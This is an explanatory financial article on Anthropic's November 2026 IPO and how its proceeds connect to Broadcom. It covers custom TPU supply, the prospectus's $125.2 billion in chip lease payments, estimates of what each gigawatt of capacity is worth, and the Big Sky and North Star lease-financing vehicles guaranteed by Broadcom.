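# What Anthropic's stock market listing means for Broadcom

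## The two companies, the share offering and the claim about Broadcom

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. In the weeks before, stock analysts and financial journalists named Broadcom, one of its suppliers, as a big winner from the listing. Broadcom makes custom AI chips, which Anthropic needs in enormous numbers. Anthropic spends more than it earns, and the listing would give it far more cash to pay for the chips.

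Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1), which sets out a company's finances, contracts and risks before an IPO, on 26 October. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, made the claim the next day. According to MarketWatch's *How Broadcom's stock can surge* (2026), he moved Broadcom from "neutral" to "buy" and raised his share price target from $350 to $400, because successful IPOs by Anthropic and its rival OpenAI should allow Broadcom to meet its financial targets. On 28 October the German site FinanzNachrichten ran an article titled *Broadcom wird größter Profiteur des Anthropic-IPOs* (2026), or "Broadcom becomes the biggest beneficiary of the Anthropic IPO". But on 16 November, three days before trading began, the same site ran *Broadcom-Aktie* (2026), a piece on whether the IPO was an opportunity or a risk for the chip maker.

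Broadcom's shares closed at $329.17 on the eve of Luria's upgrade, about a third below their peak. The fall was 32% from the record close of $481.57 on 2 June, the figure in Barron's' *Why the AI Cycle Means Broadcom Stock Has 25% Upside* (2026), and a little over 33% from the 52-week high of $495 given by Raghunath (2026) in *JPMorgan Champions Broadcom Stock as Booming AI Demand Drives Rapid Growth*.

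Luria's forecast of "significant upside" also depended on both IPOs going ahead, a condition that headlines tended to omit. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so Anthropic's listing could test only half of the forecast.

### What Broadcom and Anthropic sell

Broadcom is a "fabless" chip company, which means it designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. Its semiconductor range includes the switches and routers that carry data around a data center. It also sells software, which interactive investor's *Why Broadcom crash could be buying opportunity* describes as products for building, connecting and managing complex digital environments. The software has little to do with Anthropic. The claim about the listing concerns the chips, especially the custom accelerators.

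An accelerator is a chip that carries out many multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running neural networks mostly involve that kind of arithmetic, so AI companies buy accelerators by the hundred thousand instead of relying on ordinary processors. Nvidia sells general-purpose accelerators to anyone who can pay. Broadcom develops custom accelerators, each designed for one customer's workloads. It calls them XPUs, while analysts often call them ASICs, for application-specific integrated circuits. The customer can leave out circuits that its software never uses and get more computing from each dollar and each watt. However, it must pay design costs that make sense only at huge volumes, and fewer other people know how to use the chip.

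The best-known custom accelerator is Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Google and Broadcom have developed TPUs together for more than a decade, as MarketWatch noted. Broadly, Google decides what the chip should compute and how, and Broadcom helps turn that plan into a chip a factory can produce and supplies the finished chips. The partnership is no longer exclusive. In August 2026 Google signed a deal with Marvell, a Broadcom competitor, to develop custom AI chips, and Broadcom's shares dropped about 4% that afternoon, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026).

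Anthropic is a customer for this hardware. Former leaders of OpenAI founded it in 2021, and it sells access to its Claude models, including a chatbot and Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* that demand for the models and for Claude Code was strong before the listing. Every answer Claude gives uses accelerator time, so as Anthropic's sales grow, it needs more chips, in addition to those it uses to train the next model.

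Google owns the design of the TPU, Broadcom supplies the hardware, and Anthropic runs Claude on it. Outsiders could not see how directly Anthropic dealt with Broadcom until the call about Broadcom's results for the last quarter of its 2025 fiscal year. On that call, chief executive Hock Tan revealed that Anthropic was the unnamed $10 billion customer Broadcom had announced a quarter earlier. Kawa's *Broadcom tumbles despite top- and bottom-line beat* recounts the exchange. Anthropic buys more than accelerators, because thousands of TPUs are of little use without equipment to connect them, which Broadcom also sells.

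Google competes with Anthropic through its own AI models, but it also profits when Anthropic uses its chips, and since November it has bought Anthropic shares alongside Broadcom.

### How an IPO brings in money

Before an IPO, a company's shares belong to its founders, staff and private investors, and outsiders have no easy way to buy them. In an IPO, the company creates new shares and sells them to the public, after which they trade on an exchange. The company must then publish certain financial data, as Manx Radio's *Anthropic becomes latest AI company to go public* explained. This duty matters for the question about Broadcom because much of what investors know about its contracts with Anthropic comes from Anthropic's prospectus.

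Banks called underwriters run the sale. They advertise a price range, collect orders from investors, and settle on one price with the company the evening before trading starts. Investors who are allotted shares pay that price, and the company receives the money, less the banks' fees. Existing shareholders can also sell some of their shares in the offering and keep the money from those sales.

Once trading opens, the money paid for a share goes to the investor selling it, not to the company. The first buyer of an Anthropic share paid $83, which Anthropic received before fees. If that buyer sold the share the next morning for $111.50, the price of the first trade on Nasdaq, the second buyer's money provided the $28.50 profit, and Anthropic got none of it. Later price changes did not affect Anthropic's cash either. Singh (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's $83 IPO* that by the close on Friday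 20 November, the second day of trading, someone who had bought at $83 was 7% ahead and someone who had bought at the opening trade was 20% behind.

The offer price and the number of new shares fixed the amount of cash Anthropic raised in the sale, and this is the cash that could help Broadcom soon. Neither a jump in the share price on the first day nor a slump afterwards changed how much money Anthropic had for chips. The share price does matter to Anthropic less directly, since a company with expensive shares can raise a given sum later by issuing fewer of them.

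### The timetable and the price

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. A confidential draft lets the SEC review the accounts before competitors and investors see them. It does not commit the company to going public, and Anthropic described it as an option to do so. Private investors had just valued the company at $965 billion.

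The public version followed on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) named Nasdaq as the exchange and ANT as the symbol, but had not yet set a price range or a number of shares. Ortutay and Condon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, cited reports that the offering could raise as much as $100 billion and value the company at $1.5 trillion, possibly $2 trillion. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected that trading could begin before Thanksgiving, on 26 November, and attributed the offering to the big AI companies' revenue, which is massive but not keeping pace with their spending.

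Anthropic then marketed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised between $58 billion and $64 billion. Orders evidently far exceeded that amount. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that on 18 November the company set the price at $83, above the top of the range, and increased the number of shares to 980 million. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, the lower of the two valuations in the October reports.

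Trading began on Thursday 19 November. The first trade, at $111.50, was 34% above the offer price and put Anthropic on course for a value of $2 trillion (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, up 17% on the offer price, on a day when the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. On Friday they lost 8.5% in a wider retreat from AI shares (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026). By the morning of Tuesday 24 November they were trading below $83, less than the offer price (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026).

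### How much Anthropic raised

Most news reports put the sum at $81.3 billion, which is 980 million shares at $83 each. This figure is a poor guide to what Anthropic received. It includes shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic (2026) stated when it set the price that these holders owned 23.6 million of the 980 million shares and that it would receive nothing from their sale. The figure also leaves out two much larger amounts, which became final when the sale closed on 20 November.

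Anthropic had given its underwriters an option to buy up to 147 million more shares at the offer price within 30 days, 15% on top of the original number. Such options are routine. The banks sell the extra shares to investors at the start, so they owe shares they do not yet have. If the price rises, they use the option and the company collects the money. If it falls below the offer price, they can buy the shares more cheaply on the exchange, which supports the share price but brings the company nothing. The banks used the whole option by the Friday, while the shares were still above the $83 offer price, and Anthropic received $12.2 billion. Had they waited until the following Tuesday, buying on the exchange would have been cheaper, and Anthropic might have missed out on much of that sum.

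The other amount came from a private sale at the same price. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed seven buyers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Together they paid about $26 billion for 313 million shares of a separate class. The table shows how the amounts add up before the banks' fees.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
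|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the original offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Shares from existing holders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The sellers |
| Underwriters' extra shares | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| All parts | 1,440.3 million | $119.5 billion | |

The public offering came to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Including the private sale, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees. That is about 45% more than the headline figure, and more than the $100 billion that looked like the upper end in October.

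Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering reportedly broke SpaceX's record, but Ortutay and Condon wrote that SpaceX had raised $86 billion in June. The most likely explanation is that the $86 billion includes extra shares sold under SpaceX's own underwriters' option. Excluding a standard 15% option leaves about $75 billion, which is less than Anthropic's $81.3 billion. With the extra shares included for both companies, Anthropic's total is $93.5 billion and SpaceX's is $86 billion. Anthropic's offering was about 8 or 9% larger on either basis.

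### Four links between the listing and Broadcom

Money flows in both directions between Anthropic and Broadcom, and a listing may not help both equally. The simplest link is that Anthropic needs TPUs and networking equipment, and Broadcom earns revenue when it delivers them. Broadcom gains if the listing lets Anthropic order more or makes Anthropic more likely to be able to pay for its existing orders.

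Anthropic leases much of this hardware, an arrangement that brings Broadcom risk as well as revenue. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced a $63 billion financing with a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone. The money pays for chips and other equipment that Anthropic then leases. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for too little to repay them.

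Broadcom has also made its own loan to Anthropic, so it is a creditor as well as a supplier and has a direct interest in Anthropic's ability to repay.

The cash from the listing makes default less likely and gives Anthropic more to spend. Broadcom has no special claim to it, since Anthropic's prospectus mentioned buying other businesses and technology as well as investing in infrastructure. Some of the cash also came from Broadcom, Anthropic's supplier, which bought shares in the $26 billion private sale. Anthropic did not break down that sale by buyer. Broadcom now has a stake whose value moves with Anthropic's share price.

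## How Anthropic's demand for computing becomes Broadcom's revenue

Several other companies work on a TPU before Broadcom can deliver it, and some of what Anthropic spends on TPUs stays with them.

### From a Google design to a working rack

According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* (2026), Broadcom turns Google's chip design into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, the power management and the packaging. The packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in one unit. Google owns the software that programs the chip, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC produces the silicon.

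Broadcom has to buy both the main silicon and the memory. It can then sell either the packaged chip alone or a whole rack, a cabinet holding many TPUs and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Anthropic's first known orders were for racks.

The racks then need a building with enough electricity. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported locations for one large batch. Anthropic then runs Claude on the racks.

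TPUs reach Anthropic in two ways. Anthropic can rent them from Google Cloud, which buys the hardware from Broadcom and installs it in Google's data centers. Broadcom can also directly supply hardware meant for Anthropic. Verdict (2026) reported that the capacity due from 2027 will come by both routes. More demand for Claude helps Broadcom either way, but when Anthropic rents from Google, Broadcom's customer is Google. Figures for Broadcom's sales to Anthropic may therefore miss some of the sales that result from Anthropic's demand.

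### When Broadcom records revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company that sells goods records revenue when control of them passes to the buyer, which for chips and racks usually happens at shipment or delivery. Broadcom therefore recorded no revenue from an order that Anthropic placed in the summer of 2025 until later, as the racks shipped. On a call with analysts on 2 September 2026, Tan said that Broadcom had delivered Ironwood, the seventh generation of the TPU, in high volume to both Anthropic and Google in the quarter that ended on 2 August. The transcript is in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

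Broadcom can also book revenue before the chips are running. Tan told the analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers could deploy the chips on time. He forecast what Broadcom would ship over the next two years and added that customers did not need to have deployed all of it by then. If a data center opens six months late, Broadcom can still book the sale of the racks waiting for it. The delay is more likely to hurt the next order, since a customer with idle racks has little reason to buy more.

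Anthropic does not have to pay for everything at delivery. Epoch AI, a research group, described a deal in which a separate company borrows money to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom can collect the price of the racks near the start, while Anthropic pays in installments.

### Why racks earn a lower margin than chips

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. Broadcom earns a high margin on its own chip designs because customers pay for engineering that few other companies can do. But much of a rack consists of parts that Broadcom buys from other companies and resells at little markup.

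Selling accelerators in complete racks can raise Broadcom's gross profit while lowering its gross margin. In an invented example, Broadcom sells accelerators that cost it $4 billion for $10 billion, which gives it a gross profit of $6 billion and a margin of 60%. If it sells the same accelerators in racks, with $8 billion of other companies' parts for which it charges $8.4 billion, revenue rises to $18.4 billion and gross profit to $6.4 billion, but the margin drops to 35%.

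TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom’s Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025) raised this problem the day after Broadcom named Anthropic as the customer. In the quarter to August 2026 Broadcom's gross margin was 75%, and it forecast 73% for the next quarter, compared with 78% a year earlier. Chief financial officer Amie Thuener blamed the growing share of custom accelerators in sales and the growing amount of memory in each one. Even bare chips therefore now contain a good deal of bought-in material, so switching from racks back to chips would not fully restore the old margin.

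Broadcom's company-wide gross margin of 75% is an average of 94% for software and about 67% for semiconductors. (Thuener first gave 76% for semiconductors and corrected it later in the call. Only the lower number fits the 75% average.) Every extra dollar of sales to Anthropic lowers the average toward the semiconductor margin, or below it.

Tan responded that investors should "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which also accounts for research, sales and administration. In the semiconductor business, these costs rose 22% in a year while revenue rose 127%, so the operating margin went up. His point is fair for the past year, but operating expenses were already down to 6% of semiconductor revenue, so even eliminating them would offset only six more points of lost gross margin. Broadcom forecast that its company-wide operating margin would slip from about 68% to 66%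 in the next quarter.

### The orders, from September 2025 to April 2026

On its September 2025 results call, Broadcom announced that a new, unnamed customer had placed more than $10 billion of orders for AI racks, and raised its expectations for AI revenue in fiscal 2026. (Broadcom's fiscal years end around the start of November.)

In October Anthropic announced an agreement with Google Cloud for up to one million TPUs. Tom's Hardware put the capacity coming online under that agreement in 2026 at one gigawatt. The two figures are consistent if each TPU, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws about a kilowatt.

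On 11 December 2025, Tan named Anthropic as the September customer. He also said it had ordered another $11 billion of hardware in the latest quarter, bringing the total to $21 billion, AI Spectrum India reported. Adding this sum to the value of the October agreement would be wrong, because both concern Ironwood-era capacity arriving mainly in 2026 and the companies have not explained how much they overlap.

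In a regulatory filing on 6 April 2026, Broadcom disclosed two sets of agreements. Under the first, with Google, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and it will supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Under the second, with Google and Anthropic, Anthropic will get access through Broadcom to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing capacity from 2027, in addition to the gigawatt for 2026.

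In the second agreement, Broadcom made Anthropic's use of the capacity conditional on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", which is weaker than a fixed order. If Claude's sales disappoint, Anthropic may take less. The condition looked easy to meet at the time. Anthropic (2026) announced along with the deal that its run-rate revenue (the latest sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

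### How much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Anthropic

Broadcom described Anthropic's importance in gigawatts rather than as a percentage of revenue. In June 2026 it set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, intended to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. In September Tan said he expected Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of TPU version 8i, the generation after Ironwood, in 2027, after 1 gigawatt in 2026. He expected another 10 gigawatts in 2028. He said Anthropic was "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and would remain so in 2028, which would put it ahead of Google, whose chip it is buying.

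Tan also forecast that Broadcom's AI revenue would double from about $58 billion in fiscal 2026 to $115 billion in fiscal 2027, and double again to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, added up the gigawatts for all customers and got roughly 10 for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Anthropic accounts for half of the gigawatts in both years. If every gigawatt brought in the same revenue, Broadcom would get about $57 billion in revenue from Anthropic in fiscal 2027 and $115 billion in fiscal 2028.

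This estimate is probably high, because Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking equipment sold to companies that use other firms' accelerators. After Broadcom's March results, analysts at the bank Mizuho published a lower estimate, expecting $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Both figures are a little over a third of Broadcom's September forecasts. But Mizuho made its estimate before Tan spoke of 5 gigawatts for 2027, so Anthropic's share that year may well be between a third and a half.

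Anthropic would supply a smaller but still large share of Broadcom's total revenue, between a quarter and a third in fiscal 2027. This assumes that Broadcom's software and other chips keep selling at the rate forecast for the autumn of 2026, which would bring total revenue to about $167 billion.

### What a gigawatt is worth

The companies announce deals in gigawatts, so estimating what a deal is worth to Broadcom requires converting gigawatts into dollars. One reported price for this hardware is $60 billion for about 1.5 gigawatts, or about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing would cost $140 billion, more than double the AI revenue Broadcom expected from all its customers in fiscal 2026.

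The first deal under Broadcom's financing platform gives a similar result. Epoch AI reported that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. If the debt covered the whole price, the systems cost slightly less than $34.5 billion per gigawatt.

Broadcom's own forecasts imply a much lower number. Rasgon divided forecast revenue by gigawatts and got $11 billion to $12 billion for each. Tan did not dispute the method, though he said Broadcom conservatively assumed somewhat fewer than 30 gigawatts would go into production over the two years. If the total were 25, for example, the same revenue would work out to almost $14 billion per gigawatt.

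| Basis for the estimate | Per gigawatt | For 3.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price of $60 billion for about 1.5 gigawatts | $40 billion | $140 billion |
| Debt of $34.5 billion for just over one gigawatt | about $34 billion | about $120 billion |
| Rack orders of $21 billion, if they covered one gigawatt | $21 billion | about $74 billion |
| Rasgon's division of Broadcom's forecast | $11–12 billion | $39–42 billion |

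The $21 billion row is the least certain. If the 2025 orders covered only part of the gigawatt, and Google Cloud provided the rest, the price per gigawatt would be higher and closer to the figures from the financing deals.

At $40 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts in 2027 would bring Broadcom $200 billion, but Broadcom forecast only $115 billion from all its AI customers. Most likely, the $40 billion figure is the price of complete systems, and the $12 billion figure is the part of that price that Broadcom expects to record as revenue. Tan spoke of shipping "chips" worth $115 billion, which suggests that Broadcom will sell fewer whole racks from 2027. Other suppliers would then provide much of the rest of each system, and Google presumably charges for its design.

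A reasonable starting estimate of the April agreement's total value to Broadcom is therefore about $40 billion, not $140 billion. This estimate treats a gigawatt of one TPU generation as equal to a gigawatt of the next, although prices and memory content change. It also leaves out the condition about commercial success. The timing of the revenue is unclear, because Broadcom gave 2027 as the start date for the 3.5 gigawatts, not the year it would deliver all of them. Tan's later figure of 5 gigawatts for 2027 presumably includes some or all of that capacity.

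Rasgon also said a competitor had suggested a figure of about $40 billion of its own products per gigawatt. Tan took the comparison as proof that custom accelerators cost less than half as much as general-purpose ones. But Broadcom's revenue is only part of the price of a TPU system, while the competitor's figure may be nearly the whole price of a rival system. Complete TPU systems in the financing deals cost $34 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, which is not obviously cheaper. Tan may still be right if a gigawatt of TPUs does more work for Claude than a gigawatt of the alternatives, but the price per gigawatt doesn't measure that.

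### The lease payments in the prospectus

Anthropic expects to pay about $125.2 billion to lease Broadcom chips, according to its prospectus. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a wire story published by KSL, singled out Broadcom among the handful of large technology companies that have extensive partnerships with Anthropic.

The $125.2 billion is large even by Anthropic's standards. The company might spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and $125.2 billion is 22% of that. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Broadcom's share of those leases can't be calculated exactly, because the total includes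 more than chips and some of the Broadcom leases may be newer.

Broadcom's revenue from this hardware will be smaller than the $125.2 billion in lease payments and will mostly come earlier. The payments go first to whoever owns the equipment, and they have to cover the lenders' interest as well as the price of the equipment.

The $125.2 billion figure suggests that Anthropic had contracted for only part of Tan's outlook. At $40 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about three gigawatts, or fewer once interest is included. Tan described 16 gigawatts for Anthropic from 2026 to 2028. Some of the difference may be capacity that Anthropic will rent from Google Cloud, and later systems may cost less. But a large part is probably business that Broadcom expects and Anthropic has not yet signed for. The money from the listing could affect this unsigned business most.

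### Where the link can break

Anthropic would have to become far larger to need 16 gigawatts. Tan argued that an AI company could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt it deploys, which would make the chips easy to justify buying. At that rate, Anthropic would need 16 gigawatts only if its annual revenue reached $480 billion, about ten times the $47 billion run rate that Augment cited. Some of the capacity will go to training and earn nothing directly, so the required revenue may be lower. The later orders still depend on Anthropic growing this much, and the April filing allows for the possibility that it won't.

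Anthropic could also grow as planned but buy its computing elsewhere. Amazon is the most established alternative. At the time of the April agreement, Tom's Hardware described Amazon Web Services as Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner, with a large cluster of Amazon's own Trainium chips in Indiana. Augment reported that in the same month Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, added $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. It therefore has its own reasons to keep Claude on Trainium. Still, Broadcom expects to supply 5 gigawatts in 2027 alone, as much as the Amazon agreement provides at most over ten years.

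Anthropic also uses Nvidia's chips, mostly through cloud companies. Forkast listed several more sources of computing, including AMD's accelerators, Microsoft's Azure cloud and a SpaceX data center in Memphis. It also described a six-year, $10 billion contract for 133 megawatts of Nvidia hardware in Norway. With this many suppliers, Anthropic can place its next order elsewhere if one falls behind or raises prices. Switching takes work because engineers have to adapt software to each type of chip, but Anthropic already runs Claude on several types.

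A chip of Anthropic's own could cut Broadcom out more completely. The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip, as TSMC does for the TPU. Anthropic would still need engineers to turn its ideas into a layout. Broadcom sells that service and might win the contract, but the work might equally go to a competitor or to Anthropic's own staff. Either way, the chip is unlikely to affect Broadcom's 2027 revenue much. By Tan's account, OpenAI had been working toward custom accelerators for two or three years, and its first one, Jalapeño, began shipping only in the summer of 2026.

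Google's choices matter too, since Anthropic's TPUs are Google's product. The August agreement with Marvell gave Google another design partner, and it already had MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, working on a version called 8t. Tan stressed that Broadcom was shipping its version, 8i, before MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. He presented this as evidence that the job is hard and Broadcom does it best, but it also shows that Google is willing to pay other companies to do the work. Broadcom could lose chip revenue if Anthropic stays with TPUs but runs part of Claude on ones that MediaTek or Marvell helped to design. The agreement that could run through 2031 protects Broadcom against being dropped altogether, but Broadcom has not claimed that the agreement is exclusive.

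Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, raised another difficulty on the September call. AI companies often depend on cloud providers for land, power and buildings, and a building's owner may have its own preferences about which chips go into it. Tan agreed that this was true for now, but said that in the long run Anthropic and OpenAI would run their own data centers and choose their own chips. Forlini reported that Anthropic's prospectus includes plans for its own data centers. Those plans had hardly begun by the middle of 2026. Global Data Center Hub noted that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, a tiny amount compared with the leases it had signed.

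However, one forecast is that Broadcom's share will rise. In *Anthropic*, a note for the investment research firm 22V Research, Peterson (2026) used Anthropic's known deals to estimate that the company's computing capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. Nvidia's share would peak in 2027, and Broadcom's custom accelerators would reach more than 70% of the total.

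The arithmetic is plausible, since 70 percent of 30 gigawatts is 21 and Tan's outlook already reaches 16 by the end of 2028. Cost may push in the same direction. Peterson put recent rental deals for Nvidia's newest systems at about $16 million per megawatt per year. TPU systems at $40 billion per gigawatt cost $8 million per megawatt per year if spread over a five-year lease. Renting a building with a power supply adds $2 million, by Peterson's figure, for a total of $10 million before interest, electricity and staff. Those additional costs would narrow the gap, and might eliminate it when the comparison is with the Norwegian contract, which comes to about $12.5 million per megawatt per year.

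But the 70% forecast does not independently support Broadcom's own forecast. Peterson published it on 4 September, two days after Tan's call, and took the 5 and 10 gigawatt figures from that call. He also warned that the timing could be imprecise. If Anthropic takes fewer of those gigawatts than Tan expects, the 70% falls as well.

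## Leasing the chips through special-purpose vehicles, with Broadcom's guarantee

Tan expects Anthropic to deploy 16 gigawatts of TPUs from 2026 to 2028. At the prices in the financing deals, that hardware would cost roughly $540 billion to $640 billion, far more than Anthropic could pay up front. So Broadcom helped arrange two special-purpose vehicles in 2026. Each is a company created for a single deal, and it borrows money, buys equipment and leases it to Anthropic. The first deal was worth about $35 billion and the second $63 billion, and Broadcom guaranteed a large part of the debt in both.

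### How the money and the equipment move

Investors first put a small amount of their own money into the vehicle. They own it, and any losses come out of their money before the lenders'. In the first deal they put in about $800 million, a little over 2% of the total, according to *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a newsletter analysis of the companies' filings by capefearadvisors.

The vehicle borrows the rest. It owes the debt, so lenders can't simply demand repayment from Anthropic or Broadcom. They get a lien, a legal claim on the equipment. Senior lenders hold the first lien and junior lenders the second. If the equipment has to be sold, the junior lenders get nothing until the senior lenders are fully repaid.

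The vehicle then pays the suppliers for the accelerators and networking equipment. It now owns racks that lose value every month, and its lenders depend on Anthropic's rent.

Anthropic installs the racks and pays rent on them for several years. It never owns them, but under US accounting rules it must record its obligation to pay rent as a liability once the lease begins. The vehicle passes the rent on to the lenders as interest and repayments. If Anthropic makes every payment, the debt is paid off and Broadcom pays nothing under its guarantee. Any value left in the racks then presumably belongs to the vehicle's owners.

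If Anthropic defaults, the owners lose their money first and the junior lenders next. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall for the senior lenders. They lose money only if Broadcom can't pay either, so they are lending largely on Broadcom's credit. TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* reports that the senior debt in the first deal got investment-grade ratings because of the guarantee, and that these ratings lowered the interest. Rating agencies give these ratings to debt they consider unlikely to default, and many insurers and pension funds buy little else.

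A guarantee like this lets Broadcom get paid on delivery even when the customer is short of cash. On the September results call, reported by SiliconANGLE, Thuener said Broadcom was helping the leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and their upfront investments. The drawback is that Broadcom has to worry about the customer's finances for years after it has been paid, whereas a supplier can normally stop once it has the money.

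The lease payments are large even for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Repaying $98 billion over five years takes almost $20 billion a year before interest. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Bloomberg figures cited by TNW, so the two deals alone would take about 30% of revenue at that level. With interest, they probably account for most of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic expects to pay to lease Broadcom chips.

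### Big Sky, the first deal

Apollo and Blackstone arranged the first deal, code-named Big Sky. They were offering the debt to other investors in May 2026 and completed the financing in June. Apollo announced it as the first transaction of the financing platform set up that month with Broadcom. Anthropic would begin deploying the equipment, which totals just over a gigawatt, in mid-2026 at sites run by Fluidstack, a data center company.

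*Apollo and Blackstone Secure $35B Financing for Google’s AI Chip Leasing* reports that the debt came in three layers and that the arrangers sold about half of it to outside investors. Broadcom guaranteed the largest senior portions. According to capefearadvisors, Apollo set up the vehicle, held the equity that takes the first loss, and also bought senior notes.

Broadcom gave the terms of its guarantee in a note to its June quarterly report. On 8 June it arranged for "an investor partner" to take over agreements to buy AI racks and to lease them to "a customer". Broadcom named neither, but the amounts and dates match Apollo and Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed the customer's lease payments over five-year terms. Its exposure grows as the racks go into service, shrinks as the customer pays rent, and can reach at most $29 billion.

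That is about 83% of the $35 billion, and slightly less than the $30 billion to $31 billion that unnamed sources had given reporters. Broadcom's operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended on 3 May. At that rate, they would take almost nine months to generate the maximum amount.

Broadcom is unlikely to lose the full $29 billion even if Anthropic defaults. Accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. Broadcom said it could reduce the bill by taking over the lease or having the racks sold, but it did not estimate how much either would bring in. capefearadvisors found that none of the companies' filings gave a resale value for the racks.

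The seller of the racks is less clear. capefearadvisors says the vehicle paid Google for them, while Broadcom's note does not name the seller. If Google was the seller, Broadcom earned its revenue from Google and guaranteed rent on equipment for which it received only part of the price.

### North Star, the second deal

The second deal, Project North Star, is nearly twice as large. The lenders announced it on 26 October in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, and only Blackstone has committed to the junior debt so far. Deliveries should start in 2027. The companies described the purchase as part of the computing agreement that Broadcom disclosed in April in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

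The equipment amounts to about 1.5 gigawatts, according to *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026). North Star therefore covers a little over two fifths of the 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement. The remaining 2 gigawatts or so still need financing, unless Anthropic pays for them another way.

Chang also reported, a week before the announcement, that Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10%. Blackstone can ask for that much because the junior debt has no guarantee from Broadcom and takes losses before the senior debt. A 10% return on the $9 billion that Blackstone reportedly committed would be $900 million a year while the full amount is outstanding, which Anthropic would pay through the rent.

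The reported layers of North Star don't add up to $63 billion. The Wall Street Journal put the senior debt at about $42 billion and the junior debt at about $18 billion, for a total of about $60 billion, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion in a story KSL carried as *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The companies disclosed only the total.

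| Report | Senior debt | Junior debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, August (a plan for Anthropic and other companies) | $60–70 billion | about $30 billion | up to $100 billion |
| Wall Street Journal, 27 October | about $42 billion | about $18 billion | $60 billion |
| Reuters, 26 October | about $43.5 billion | $19.5 billion, by subtraction | $63 billion |

The Journal's split is probably an old one. Wallstreetcn had published the same two figures on 6 October, when the whole package stood at $60 billion. Reuters calculated that its own figure was 69% of the announced total, which leaves $19.5 billion for the junior debt and any money from the vehicle's owners. (The senior debt is also separate from the loan of up to $42 billion that Broadcom itself agreed to make to Anthropic, although the amounts are confusingly similar.)

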